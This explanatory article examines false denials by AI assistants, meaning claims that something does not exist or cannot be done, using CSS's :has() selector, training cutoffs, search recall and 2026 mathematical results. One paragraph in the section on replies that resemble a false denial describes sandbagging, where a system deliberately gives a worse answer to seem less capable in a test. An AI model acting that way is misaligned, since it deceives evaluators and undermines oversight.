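# False claims by AI assistants that something does not exist, did not happen or cannot be done

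## What counts as a false "can't" answer?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini sometimes tell users that a thing does not exist, an event did not happen, a problem has no solution or a task is impossible. Such a statement is a *negative claim*. Many negative claims are true, and users need them. A *false denial* is a negative claim that an assistant states as fact and that is false when the assistant makes it. It can come from outdated training data, a search that missed something, or a failed attempt that the assistant treats as proof of impossibility.

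CSS, the language for styling web pages, offers a well-documented example. Every CSS rule starts with a selector, which picks out the parts of the page to style. For more than twenty years, a selector could pick out images inside links, but it could not pick out links by whether they contained an image. Developers called the missing feature a parent selector, because an element is the "parent" of whatever it contains.

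Wagner (1999) asked a public mailing list on web styling why CSS had no parent selector, and mentioned a small JavaScript hack that had once done the job. On the same list, van Kesteren (2004) guessed that the feature might come in CSS4, or that "perhaps CSS will never have it". CSS-Tricks' *Parent Selectors in CSS* (2010) still told readers arriving from search engines that "there are no parent selectors in CSS, not even in CSS3".

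The main obstacle was speed. According to WebKit's *Using :has() as a CSS Parent Selector and much more*, the group that writes the CSS standard discussed the idea many times over two decades, but making browsers do the calculations fast enough "seemed impossible". Engineers on WebKit, the engine in Apple's Safari browser, then achieved the necessary speed with new caching and filtering methods, and the selector shipped as `:has()`. The pattern `figure:has(figcaption)` now selects any figure that contains a caption. Web Platform DX's *:has()*, a public record of browser support, dates the selector's release to 14 March 2022 in Safari, 2 September 2022 in Chrome and 19 December 2023 in Firefox.

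So "CSS has no way to select a parent element" was true for a long time and is now false. An assistant that states it today makes a false denial, specifically an *outdated negative claim*, which was true when people wrote the training data but has since become false. Kinlan, who leads developer relations for Chrome, reports the general pattern in *please mind the model gap*, in which models call a feature poorly supported when every major browser has had it for a year. Kinlan gives no example involving `:has()`, so the CSS sentence is an illustration, not a quotation from any product.

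The claim became false in March 2022 for a developer building only for Safari. A developer whose site had to work in Firefox had good reason to act as if it were true until December 2023. Cautious teams might have waited longer, since Chrome's *Get started with Modern Web Guidance* reserves the label "widely available" for features that the major browser engines have all supported for at least 30 months. `:has()` reached that point in June 2026. A user told only "no" can't tell which of these standards the assistant applied.

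### Four forms and three grounds

Negative claims take four forms:

- A thing does not exist: "CSS has no parent selector."
- An event did not happen: "Firefox never added `:has()`." This was true until 19 December 2023.
- A problem has no known solution: "Nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis." This was true until November 2026.
- A task cannot be done: "No browser can match parent elements fast enough to be useful." The WebKit engineers disproved this by doing it.

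The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on 20 November 2026 that he had found a proof while working with the company's model Claude. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day. Textbooks had described the hypothesis as unproven for generations, and that statement was now out of date.

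An assistant can easily turn a true claim that a tool does not exist into a false claim that a task can't be done. In 1999 CSS had no parent selector, but it was still possible to style an element according to its contents, because Wagner had already done so in JavaScript. The second claim is much broader, and the user may not notice the shift from one to the other.

A speaker may also say "can't" for any of three reasons, and the word doesn't show which one applies. The first is that someone has proved the thing impossible. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no procedure with a compass and an unmarked straightedge will divide every angle into three equal parts, though two marks on the straightedge are enough to make it possible. The second is that people have tried and not managed it so far, as with proving the Riemann hypothesis, which has been open for 167 years. The third is that the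 speaker hasn't come across a way to do it.

A web designer who said in 2010 that "you can't select a parent in CSS" might have meant that no such selector could ever work, that no browser had one yet, or that the designer had never heard of one. The accurate claim was that no browser had one yet. The CSS-Tricks post that opens with a flat denial also quotes the developer Jonathan Snook, who expected a parent selector to be slow but called it "not technically impossible". Repeating only the post's opening sentence would make a limitation of browsers at the time sound permanent.

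The basis for a "can't" matters because it determines how long the answer will stay true. A "can't" based on a proof holds permanently under the proof's conditions. One that means "not so far" can become false any day without notice, and one that means "not that I know of" may have been false from the start.

### Where an assistant's information comes from

"Not that I know of" means something unusual when an AI assistant says it. An assistant is built on a language model, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called *weights*. Developers train the model on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, by repeatedly having it predict the next fragment of a passage and adjusting the weights to improve the prediction. They then train it on sample conversations and ratings of replies so that it can answer questions. The model retains what it learned about CSS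 as a tendency to produce some sentences rather than others, not as a set of dated records. Two decades of complaints about the missing parent selector may have helped to form that tendency.

The *training cutoff* is the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested models on recent events and found that cutoffs often lie far from release dates, and that a single model frequently has several partial cutoffs from different phases of its training. According to the online checklist Llamaha, Anthropic publishes both the last date in each model's training data and the date through which the model is most trustworthy. Models often give the wrong cutoff when asked, according to *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026).

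Kinlan measures how far models lag behind the web by counting browser releases. By the time of the essay, a model with a cutoff of January 2025 was more than fifteen stable versions of Chrome behind, each with new features and new data on what browsers support. The lag differs between models, so when a coding tool switches models to save money, it also changes how current its knowledge of the web is, without telling the user.

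Many assistants can also search. The text they find goes into the model's *context*, the text it processes together with the user's question, and doesn't change the weights. Kinlan tested the two separately in *The web the model sees*. Models could not recall the contents of a page missing from their training data when given only its address, but they recovered when given the page itself. They recalled nothing from ChromeStatus.com, a site about browser features that needs JavaScript to display its content. Kinlan found that large web collections such as Common Crawl had not captured that content, so a model may have learned nothing from a page even if the page is older than the cutoff.

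An assistant can fill such gaps by searching, but it may not search, or the results may address only part of the question. *Coverage* is how much of a question's scope the available evidence addresses. Ten pages about Chrome, however current, give poor coverage for a question about all browsers.

Assistants that act through tools, usually called agents, also get information from their own attempts. Suppose an agent tries ten ways to fix a program, fails each time and reports that no fix exists, when one does. Its failures are evidence about the ten ways it tried, but they don't rule out others. Declaring a solvable problem unsolvable is called *false unsolvability*.

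### Replies that resemble a false denial

If a user asks whether CSS can style a figure according to whether it has a caption, "no" is a false denial, because CSS can do this. *Abstention* means saying that one does not know or cannot tell, without asserting that the thing is absent or impossible. An assistant that answers "I don't know whether browsers support that" may disappoint the user, but it has made no false claim about CSS, and the user still has a reason to look.

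Abstention is not always the better choice, though. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) names two opposite mistakes. *Over-closure* is answering "no" when the evidence is too incomplete to support it, and *under-closure* is answering "unknown" when the evidence is complete enough to support "no". Suppose an assistant has only Firefox's release notes for 2022, which list no support for `:has()`. If the question is whether any browser had it that year, "no" is over-closure, and also wrong, because Safari and Chrome did. If the question is whether Firefox had it, and the notes are complete, "unknown" is under-closure. Over-closure and false denial often occur together, but they are separate faults, because an assistant can say "no" on thin evidence and happen to be right.

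In a *refusal*, the model declines to help for reasons of policy or safety, whether or not it is able to. For example, a bank's customer-service assistant may be instructed not to answer programming questions. Refusals often use the words "I can't help with that", so a user may mistake a rule for an inability. If the bank's assistant also says that a CSS feature doesn't exist when it does, it has made a false denial in addition to the refusal.

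Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is harder to recognise. The system could give the right answer but strategically gives a worse one, for instance to appear less capable in a test. The reply may match an ordinary mistake word for word, so to tell them apart an investigator has to see how the same system behaves under other conditions.

For some questions, the right reply is a negative claim. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests how models answer from documents supplied with the question, includes several questions with false premises. One asks how many Model Z cars sold, when the document makes clear that the manufacturer never released the Model Z. Another asks for the burial place of a woman who is alive and living in London. A good reply corrects the premise. (The benchmark classes this as a kind of refusal, a wider use of the word than the one above.) Such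 replies are easy to grade against the document. Without it, the same reply, "there is no Model Z", could be a correction if the car never came out or a false denial if it came out after the training cutoff.

The opposite error is to invent a positive answer. In 2008 the developer Shaun Inman proposed writing a parent selector as `a < img`. Browsers never adopted that syntax, so an assistant that offered it as working code would be inventing a plausible feature. Agents make this kind of error, called *false continuation*, when they carry on with a task they cannot complete with the tools available.

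Reducing invention tends to increase false denial, and *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) offers some experimental evidence of this. Yang and Wang wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a solvable version and a version made physically impossible by changing a value or assumption. Models had to mark each reply "solved" or "cannot solve", with no warning that a problem might be faulty. Three recent models failed to reject the impossible version in 12 of 90 replies. Yang and Wang later retested four models from one provider, replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for an explanation of the defect. Rejections rose significantly in three of the four models, but three of the four solved fewer valid problems. The retest shows that a gain on impossible problems can come with a loss on possible ones, but not whether the new label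 or the request for an explanation was responsible, because both changed at once.

Web search can likewise both help and mislead an assistant. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models with questions about concepts that do not exist, found that web search often helps them abstain, probably because the search finds nothing. But an empty results page can also lead an assistant to deny something real. The paper's own list of concepts had a minor form of this problem. It counted concepts as nonexistent if they were missing from a large web collection, but a web search later flagged 4.6% of them as existing.

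### What a false denial costs

The most obvious harm is to a user who drops a workable plan or takes a longer route. A developer who hears that CSS has no parent selector may abandon a design, or write in 2026 the kind of JavaScript workaround that Wagner needed in 1999. An assistant can also imply that something can't be done without saying so. In freeCodeCamp's *How to Stop Your AI Coding Agent from Writing Outdated Code*, an agent asked for a tooltip wrote a whole layer of JavaScript to handle the Escape key, touch and clicks outside the box, and nobody reading that code would have learned that there was an alternative. Given current guidance, the agent wrote a version with no JavaScript of its own, though one of that version's two main features was still experimental and needed extra code to run in most browsers.

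These false claims also harm people who make new things. If assistants describe a new library or browser feature as missing or unsupported, it may lose users who never hear of it from anyone else.

When an assistant wrongly denies a news event, it damages trust in true reports. Someone who read about the Riemann proof in November 2026 and checked with an assistant that couldn't search the web could have concluded that the story was a hoax.

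A false denial also discourages people from looking for the answer that would correct it. A developer who is given made-up syntax like `a < img` will find that it fails the first time they try it, but one who accepts that CSS can't do something has no code to test.

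## Why is a negative claim harder to verify than a positive one?

A negative claim is harder to verify because it covers every candidate, even if it sounds as though it concerns one missing thing. To check the claim "some browser supports `:has()`", a developer needs only one browser in which a test page works, such as Safari. To check "no browser supports `:has()`", the developer would have to try every browser, including any they have never heard of. In logical notation, the positive claim is ∃x P(x), "some x has the property P", and its denial is equivalent to ∀x ¬P(x), "every x lacks the property P".

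The philosopher Karl Popper made this difference central to his theory of science. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he argued that no number of observations can verify a law about all places and times, while one counterexample can refute it. He also noted that scientists can phrase such laws as prohibitions, so that the conservation of energy becomes "there is no perpetual motion machine". Conversely, one specimen can verify a claim that something exists somewhere, but no search of a limited region can refute it.

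People often shorten this to "you can't prove a negative". Standage (2011), in *You can show something is definitely dangerous, but not definitely safe*, complains that the public keeps asking for proof that a technology does no harm, which is as impossible as proving that there are no black swans. (There are black swans. Europeans denied it until Dutch sailors met some in Australia in 1697.)

The philosopher Steven Hales calls the belief that you can't prove a negative "flatly, 100% wrong" in *You Can Prove a Negative* (2005). The blog post *Things that (probably) don't exist* (2007) summarises his argument that any claim can be turned into a negative one by double negation. For example, "Safari supports `:has()`" is the same claim as "it is not the case that Safari lacks `:has()`". Hales also gives a valid proof that unicorns never existed. If they had, the fossil record would contain evidence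 of them, and it contains none. This proof isn't beyond all doubt, but Hales thinks we can prove a negative as well as we can prove anything else.

Hales is right about the logic, but all the difficulty in the unicorn argument is in its first premise, that if unicorns had existed, they would have left fossils and palaeontologists would have found them by now. Someone who doesn't know whether that is true can't conclude from the absence of fossils that unicorns never existed.

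The difficulty disappears in two situations. The first is when the candidates form a short, complete list. Anyone can confirm that no US state has a name containing the letter Q by reading the fifty names. The second is when the claim can be proved by contradiction. If there were a largest prime number, the primes would form a finite list. Multiplying them all together and adding 1 would give a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list. Its prime factors would therefore be missing from a list that was supposed to contain every prime. This proof rules out infinitely many candidates without examining any of them.

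### When a missing record means "no"

Everyday records often rely on complete lists. A railway with 100 stations has 9,900 possible pairs of departure and destination. If direct trains serve 300 of them, the railway prints only those 300 in its timetable, and passengers infer that the other 9,600 have no direct train.

*On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) sets out the two policies that a question-answering program can follow. Under the *open-world assumption*, the program gives only the answers it can prove from its data, and a missing fact remains unknown. Under the *closed-world assumption*, the program takes a basic fact to be false if it can't prove it. Passengers make the closed-world assumption when they conclude from a timetable that an unlisted train doesn't run. The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* points out that facts and simple if-then rules never imply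 a negation by themselves, so someone has to add the assumption that the data are complete.

The closed-world assumption, which treats any statement a program can't prove as false, can produce contradictions even when the data are correct. Suppose a database records only that a feature arrived in version 120 or version 121 of a browser. The program can't prove that it arrived in 120, so it treats that as false. It does the same for 121, and the two results together contradict the data. Reiter showed that such contradictions can't arise in Horn databases, which exclude "either A or B" statements of this kind, but these statements are common in ordinary prose.

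The programming language Prolog has used a related rule since the 1970s, which lets a program infer "not P" if every possible proof of P fails. *Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) describes this rule and shows that the negatives it produces also follow from a "completed" database, in which each "if" in the rules is read as "if and only if". For example, "there is a direct train if the timetable lists one" becomes "there is a direct train if, and only if, the timetable lists one".

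Clark's rule requires every possible proof to fail. A Prolog program can meet this requirement because it can try every proof its database allows. An assistant that has read three search results has not checked every source that could contain the answer. For most questions the web is an open world, though some pages are complete for a particular purpose, such as an official register of the companies in one country. *When Absence Is Evidence* tests language models on this same condition, whether a source is complete for the question asked.

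New data can also make a negative conclusion false while leaving the positive ones true. If the railway adds a train, every direct connection a passenger found in the old timetable is still there, but one of the 9,600 negatives is now false.

### What an empty search is worth

Most searches are useful but incomplete, and probability can show how much an empty result should count. Suppose somebody asks an assistant whether each of 1,000 things exists, and 500 of them do. The assistant uses a search that finds an existing thing 80% of the time and never reports something that isn't there. It finds 400 of the 500 real things and misses 100. It also finds nothing for the 500 things that don't exist, so 600 searches come back empty. If the assistant answers "no" after every empty search, 100 of those 600 answers, or one in six, are false denials.

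The general formula comes from Bayes' rule. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the thing exists. Let r be the search's recall, the probability that it finds the thing if the thing exists. An empty result can come about in two ways. Either the thing exists and the search missed it, with probability p(1 − r), or it doesn't exist, with probability 1 − p. The chance that it exists after all is the first as a share of the total:

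p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

With p = 0.5 and r = 0.8, this is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, as in the count above. With a weak search, r = 0.3, it is 0.35/0.85, or about 0.41, only a little below the user's starting estimate of 0.5.

The starting probability that something exists matters as much as the quality of the search. A user who asks whether someone has proved the Riemann hypothesis may be asking because of a newspaper report, so the probability that a proof exists might start at 90%. A weak search that finds nothing lowers it only to 86%, and even a better search lowers it only to 64%. To bring it below 5%, the search would need a more than 99% chance of finding a proof if one exists.

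An empty search multiplies the odds that the thing exists by 1 − r, where r is the search's recall. Two independent empty searches with a recall of 0.8 each take even odds to 1 to 25, or a probability of about 0.04. But searches are often far from independent. If a page is missing from a search engine's index, rephrasing the query ten times won't find it, and the repeated empty results add no evidence. The same goes for an agent that tries ten versions of one idea for fixing a program. Standage advises anyone who has looked for harm and found none to look again "in a different way", and a second search lowers the odds more when it doesn't share the first one's blind spots.

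An empty search is some evidence of absence whenever the search could have found the thing. If r, the chance that the search would find the thing if it exists, is above zero and the matter isn't already certain, multiplying the odds that it exists by 1 − r lowers them. This calculation doesn't support the slogan that Standage quotes, "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", as a general rule. The philosopher Elliott Sober examined the slogan in 2009 by asking how probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. For an empty search, those probabilities are 1 − r if the thing exists and 1 if it doesn't. One of Sober's examples was the failure to find a fossil intermediate between two species, which may count only slightly against a common ancestor if such fossils rarely survive.

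The slogan is much better as a warning about weak searches. The statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland used it as the title of a 1995 note in the *British Medical Journal* about clinical trials. Doctors often call a trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference between two treatments, but a small trial could easily miss a real difference. A trial's statistical power, its chance of detecting a difference of a given size, corresponds to r here.

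The slogan is exactly right when r = 0. A model whose training data stop in January 2025 has essentially no chance of recalling an event from 2026, so its failure to recall one should not change the odds that the event happened.

### Certificates

Some claims come with a *certificate*, a piece of evidence that anyone can check without repeating the work of finding it. For positive claims, the certificate is often short. A standard example in computer science is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of values for true-or-false variables satisfies every condition in a formula. Each condition combines three variables or their negations with "or". If the answer is yes, a list of the values proves it. For a formula with 100 variables, the list has 100 entries, and a computer can check it almost instantly.

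If no choice of values meets all the conditions, there is no list of values to show as proof. Trying every combination would mean checking about 10^30 of them. Sometimes there is a shortcut. For example, the four conditions "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y", limited to two variables each for brevity, cannot all hold, because the first two together require x to be true and the last two together require x to be false.

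The problem 3-SAT asks whether a certain kind of logical formula has a solution. Computer scientists don't know whether every "no" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate that can be checked quickly, and in co-NP if every "no" has one. 3-SAT is in NP. Most researchers expect that it isn't in co-NP, which would mean that some formulas without a solution have no short proof of that fact under any rules of proof, but nobody has proved this.

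Armin Haken showed in 1985 that the step-by-step method used on the four conditions above needs exponentially long proofs to show that n + 1 pigeons cannot fit into n holes with no two sharing. A person can prove the same thing in one line by counting. So the length of an impossibility proof may depend on the method as well as the problem.

In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether one can colour the whole numbers from 1 to N red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. This is possible for N = 7,824, and a list of 7,824 colours is enough to prove it. Their computer proof that it is impossible for N = 7,825 took up about 200 terabytes.

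A recent result has made it easier, though still not easy, to prove that a 3-SAT formula has no solution. The exponential-time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that any method for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog run by two theorists, describes an OpenAI algorithm that takes fewer steps than any such bound once n is large enough. The algorithm also counts the solutions, so a full record of a run that ends with a count of zero proves that the formula has none. That record is shorter than the hypothesis would have allowed, but still enormously longer than the list of n values that can prove a solution exists.

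A user can test an example that an assistant offers, such as the made-up selector `a < img`. An answer of "no" gives the user something to check only if the assistant also provides a proof or refers to a complete list.

### How "not yet" expires

Once somebody has proved a theorem or released a browser feature, it will always be true that they did, but a claim that nobody has done so can later become false.

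A simple model shows how fast this can happen. Suppose a "not yet" claim has a constant *hazard* of h per year, meaning that the chance that somebody does the thing in any short stretch of d years is about hd. The claim survives that stretch with probability of about 1 − hd. Multiplying these probabilities over all the short stretches in t years gives a survival probability of exp(−ht).

For a model in use 18 months after its training cutoff, t is 1.5. If h = 0.1, a claim that was true at the cutoff is still true with probability exp(−0.15), or about 0.86. If h = 0.5, which might be reasonable for a feature that browser makers are already building, the probability is exp(−0.75), or about 0.47. A model that had learned 1,000 such claims would be wrong about roughly 140 of them if h = 0.1 and roughly 530 if h = 0.5.

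The chance that a claim has expired can also serve as the p in Bayes' rule, if the assistant searches before answering and finds nothing:

| Yearly hazard | Chance the claim has expired after 18 months | After an empty search with recall 0.3 | After an empty search with recall 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 44% | 18% |

In a fast-moving field, there is nearly a one in five chance that the "no" is false even after the good search. These numbers may underestimate the risk, because people don't choose their questions at random. A surge of questions about an old unsolved problem may well mean that somebody has just solved it.

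The model's weakest assumption is that the hazard h is constant. In early November 2026 the Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years. A crude estimate from that record would put h at about 1/167 a year, and the chance of the problem staying open for another 18 months at 99%. It was solved within weeks. One unlucky event can't refute a 99% forecast, but this one was suspect because AI had changed how much work people could put into such problems. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects reactions to the proof, including Quanta Magazine's comparison with the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI had released in October, most of them from a single prompt. When the hazard varies, one adds it up over the period instead of multiplying h by t. A year at 0.1 followed by half a year at 1 gives a chance of exp(−0.6), or about 0.55, that the problem stays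 open, whereas a constant 0.1 would give 0.86.

### Three mathematical limits in 2026

The Riemann hypothesis is a negative claim about the points where the zeta function equals zero. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) states it as the claim that all the non-trivial zeros lie on a single line, which means that there are none anywhere else. One zero off the line would have refuted it, and the location of that zero would have been a short certificate. Mathematicians had checked more than 12 trillion zeros and found every one on the line, according to *Levent Alpöge’s AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026), but such checks could never prove the hypothesis because there are infinitely many zeros.

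Alpöge's proof covers all of them, and its certificate is 17 million lines of Lean code. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. People could still check it within a day, because checking a formal proof is mechanical. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they did it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, since a correct proof of a different statement would be no use. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the steps. Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that Lean's users run several checkers because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others too. Breitner wrote one of the checkers used on the proof, and that checker comes with a formal proof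 that it can't accept a false proof.

So "nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis" became false at the moment when "no zero lies off the line" became a proved fact.

The 3SUM hypothesis was a different kind of negative claim. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and decades of work had improved it only slightly. Researchers came to assume that no method could solve the problem in n^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε above zero, and they used this assumption to argue that many other problems were hard as well.

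The theorist Bill Gasarch wrote down the grounds for the belief about 3SUM roughly two years before it proved false, and later published that text in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Many people had tried and failed to find a faster method, which Gasarch noted "is not mathematical evidence". There was also no theorem tying 3SUM to a whole class of hard problems, as there is for 3-SAT. That left Gasarch's opinion that the limit was real. Gasarch also described two other limits as widely believed: the exponential-time hypothesis and a limit on how fast the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network can be found. All three turned out to be false in October 2026.

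*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes the 3SUM hypothesis by giving a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps. Claude discovered the algorithm, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. For a million numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.01, so the method would save only about 1% of the steps if all else were equal. But the hypothesis covered every method, so one faster method was enough to refute it.

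Earlier proofs of impossibility for 3SUM covered only restricted kinds of method. A procedure that works only by testing the signs of simple sums of three input numbers needs about n² steps. The new algorithm instead uses known techniques to turn the question into one about triangles in a network that no longer involves the original numbers, and counts the triangles by matrix multiplication. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches using other algebraic identities, without success. Claude's algorithm uses an older identity, due to Arnold Schönhage.

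The refutation also shows that many negative claims can go out of date at once. Researchers had linked 3SUM and the shortest-paths problem to many others, so that a faster method for one would yield faster methods for the rest. They had mainly used these links to argue that the other problems were hard too. When the new algorithm appeared, Alman and Vassilevska Williams could use the same links to list faster methods for a whole series of problems, including a standard way of comparing RNA structures, which made many statements that no substantially faster method was known out of date.

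The statement "no faster method is known" was true until October, but "no faster method exists" was always false. A model that learned the second statement from its training data learned a mistake, regardless of where its cutoff fell in the preceding decades.

Matrix multiplication now has the kind of limit that 3SUM only seemed to have. The school method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen found a method in 1969 that needs about n^2.81, and by 2024 others had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. The answer has n² entries, so the exponent can't go below 2, and many researchers expected it to get there. Chris Umans of the California Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine (2021) that he wanted the exponent to be two because it's beautiful.

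The true exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, or 2.25. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes how the answer was established in two parts. In early October, OpenAI released a proof that 9/4 is achievable. Three mathematicians, Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam, then showed that this type of argument could never do better than 9/4, which left open whether another type could. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no type of argument can do better.

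The proof that no method beats 9/4 is by contradiction, like the proof that there is no largest prime, but it is 111 pages long. It supposes that some method does beat 9/4. That method could then be used to repeatedly shrink a type of computing network that tests whether all the items in a list are different. The network would eventually become smaller than a separate theorem allows, so no such method can exist, including any that nobody has thought of yet. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that an outside group rebuilt the Lean version of the proof and that it passed two separate proof checkers.

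Even this proof that something cannot be done applies only to methods that compute the exact answer by ordinary arithmetic on the entries. Maier's account of the theorem implies that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables takes at least about 2.8 million multiplications or divisions, while the school method takes a billion multiplications. The minimum is a number of operations, not a limit on how fast a computer can carry them out.

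An assistant whose training data end before October 2026 is likely to be wrong about both problems. It will have learned that 3SUM probably can't be solved in less than n² time, but people have now done so. It will also have learned that n² time is a reasonable hope for matrix multiplication, when in fact it is impossible.

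## Why does a model not notice that its knowledge is out of date?

Sentences in a model's training data stay in the present tense after the facts change. For example, if the data end in June 2022, three months after Safari added the parent selector `:has()`, they contain two decades of statements, usually undated, that CSS has no parent selector. Only text from the last three months could mention Safari's support, and none could report the later releases in Chrome and Firefox.

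A developer then asks the model, in December 2026, whether browsers support a parent selector. Without a search, the model gives the reply its training made most probable, which is likely to be the old sentence in the present tense. It may also give that sentence a high probability, because the training text contained few competing answers. The probability mostly reflects how consistent the training text was, although it looks like confidence. Text written before a change can agree completely on a fact that is now out of date.

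### What year is it?

People can tell that information is old partly because they know today's date. A model has only the dates in its training data and its context. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured which year models treat as the present. It gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". The first year for which the second group was more probable counted as the model's present. Across 13 models without any conversational training, that year was on average about ten months away from the end of the training data, so by default these models write as if it were still around that time.

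Developers can put today's date in the instructions an assistant receives before the user's question. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this on a small model they had trained with dated instructions. The model named the stated year correctly for 94.6% of the 351 years tested, but its verb tenses matched the stated year for only 1.7%. The best of the other models they tested always named the stated year, and its verb tenses matched about half the time. So a model can give the right date when asked and still write as if it were an earlier year. Verb tense is a narrow test, and it doesn't show how often a stated date prevents a false denial. But even a model that used the date perfectly could infer from it only that time had passed, not what had happened since.

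### Declared and measured cutoffs

How much a model has missed depends on when its training data end, and the developer's stated cutoff is only a rough guide to that date. To build *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik and colleagues chose 1,713 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025, about seven per week. They picked questions that a model could not easily have answered before the news came out. They told each model to write "I don't know" rather than speculate, and a second model graded the answers from 0 to 2. They then used a statistical procedure to look for dates after which the average score dropped abruptly.

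| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Cutoff the model gave when asked | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023 and May 2024 |
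| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced most of them. The developer's stated cutoff matches the measured one for GPT-4o, but GPT-OSS-120B's score dropped ten months before the cutoff its developer stated. When asked, GPT-OSS-120B gave a cutoff two years before that drop.

A model can have several partial cutoffs because developers train it in phases. They might start with a large collection of web pages that ends in one year, continue with a smaller, newer collection, and finish with sample conversations written later still. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 points on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events between then and December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. It had learned about some events in the middle period but not others. OLMo 2, a model whose training data are public, provides more direct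 evidence that phases matter. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the year implied by the model's verbs moved forward by two years when its developers switched to the second collection.

Training phases may not explain every drop. In *LLMLagBench*'s results, at least eleven models from nine companies have their first drop in the same eight days of February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase at the same time, so a common cause seems more plausible, such as a web collection they all used or a change in the difficulty of the benchmark's questions. Conversational training can also distort the measurement, because a model that has learned to decline questions about recent events will score badly even on events its data covered.

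The models also differed in how often they avoided answering. After its last drop, Claude Sonnet 4 abstained or gave an evasive reply to 95% of questions. GPT-OSS-120B did so for 32% and the small Gemma 3 4B for only 13%, although the instructions invited them to say "I don't know". Most of the answers they gave instead were wrong.

Some of these wrong answers can be false denials. One question asks when the boxer George Foreman died (21 March 2025). Pęzik and colleagues warn that a model may reply that Foreman "is still alive as of 2025", and that the automatic grader may accept this because it sounds reasonable. Other questions give no hint that recent events matter. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action, it relied on older, laxer American standards and expressed no doubt. The level was exactly the limit the European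 Union had adopted in February 2024, after the model's training data ended.

A model can also lack knowledge of an event that happened well before its cutoff. In *TiEBe*, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) asked nine models about notable events in 22 countries. They analysed events before 2023 separately to rule out cutoffs as an explanation. For these events, the models' accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower for nine of the countries than for the United States, and the largest gap was 40 points. Accuracy tended to be higher for countries with larger economies, probably because more of the training text is about them. A user therefore can't assume from the stated cutoff that a model knows about an election in a poorly covered country, even if the election took place years earlier.

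### Old text outnumbers new text

Medicine is a good field for testing outdated negative claims, because later trials can overturn the common verdict that "there is not enough evidence that this works". *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) used reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials and updates its conclusions. It found 512 questions on which the verdict had changed. In 360 of these, the older verdict was that the evidence refuted the claim or was insufficient. For example, Cochrane concluded in 2011 that larger trials were needed to tell whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. In 2019 it concluded that they may reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly.

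Eight models gave the outdated verdict on 32% to 41% of the questions. Random guessing among the three possible verdicts would produce the outdated one a third of the time, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The figures also combine negative and positive verdicts, so they don't show how often the models made outdated negative claims.

Vladika and colleagues searched OLMo 2's public training data for the title of every review and found that older reviews generally appeared more often, since other writers had had more time to cite and discuss them. Most of the new verdicts also dated from before 2023, when the models' data ended. So the training data probably included the updates, but it included more of the older material.

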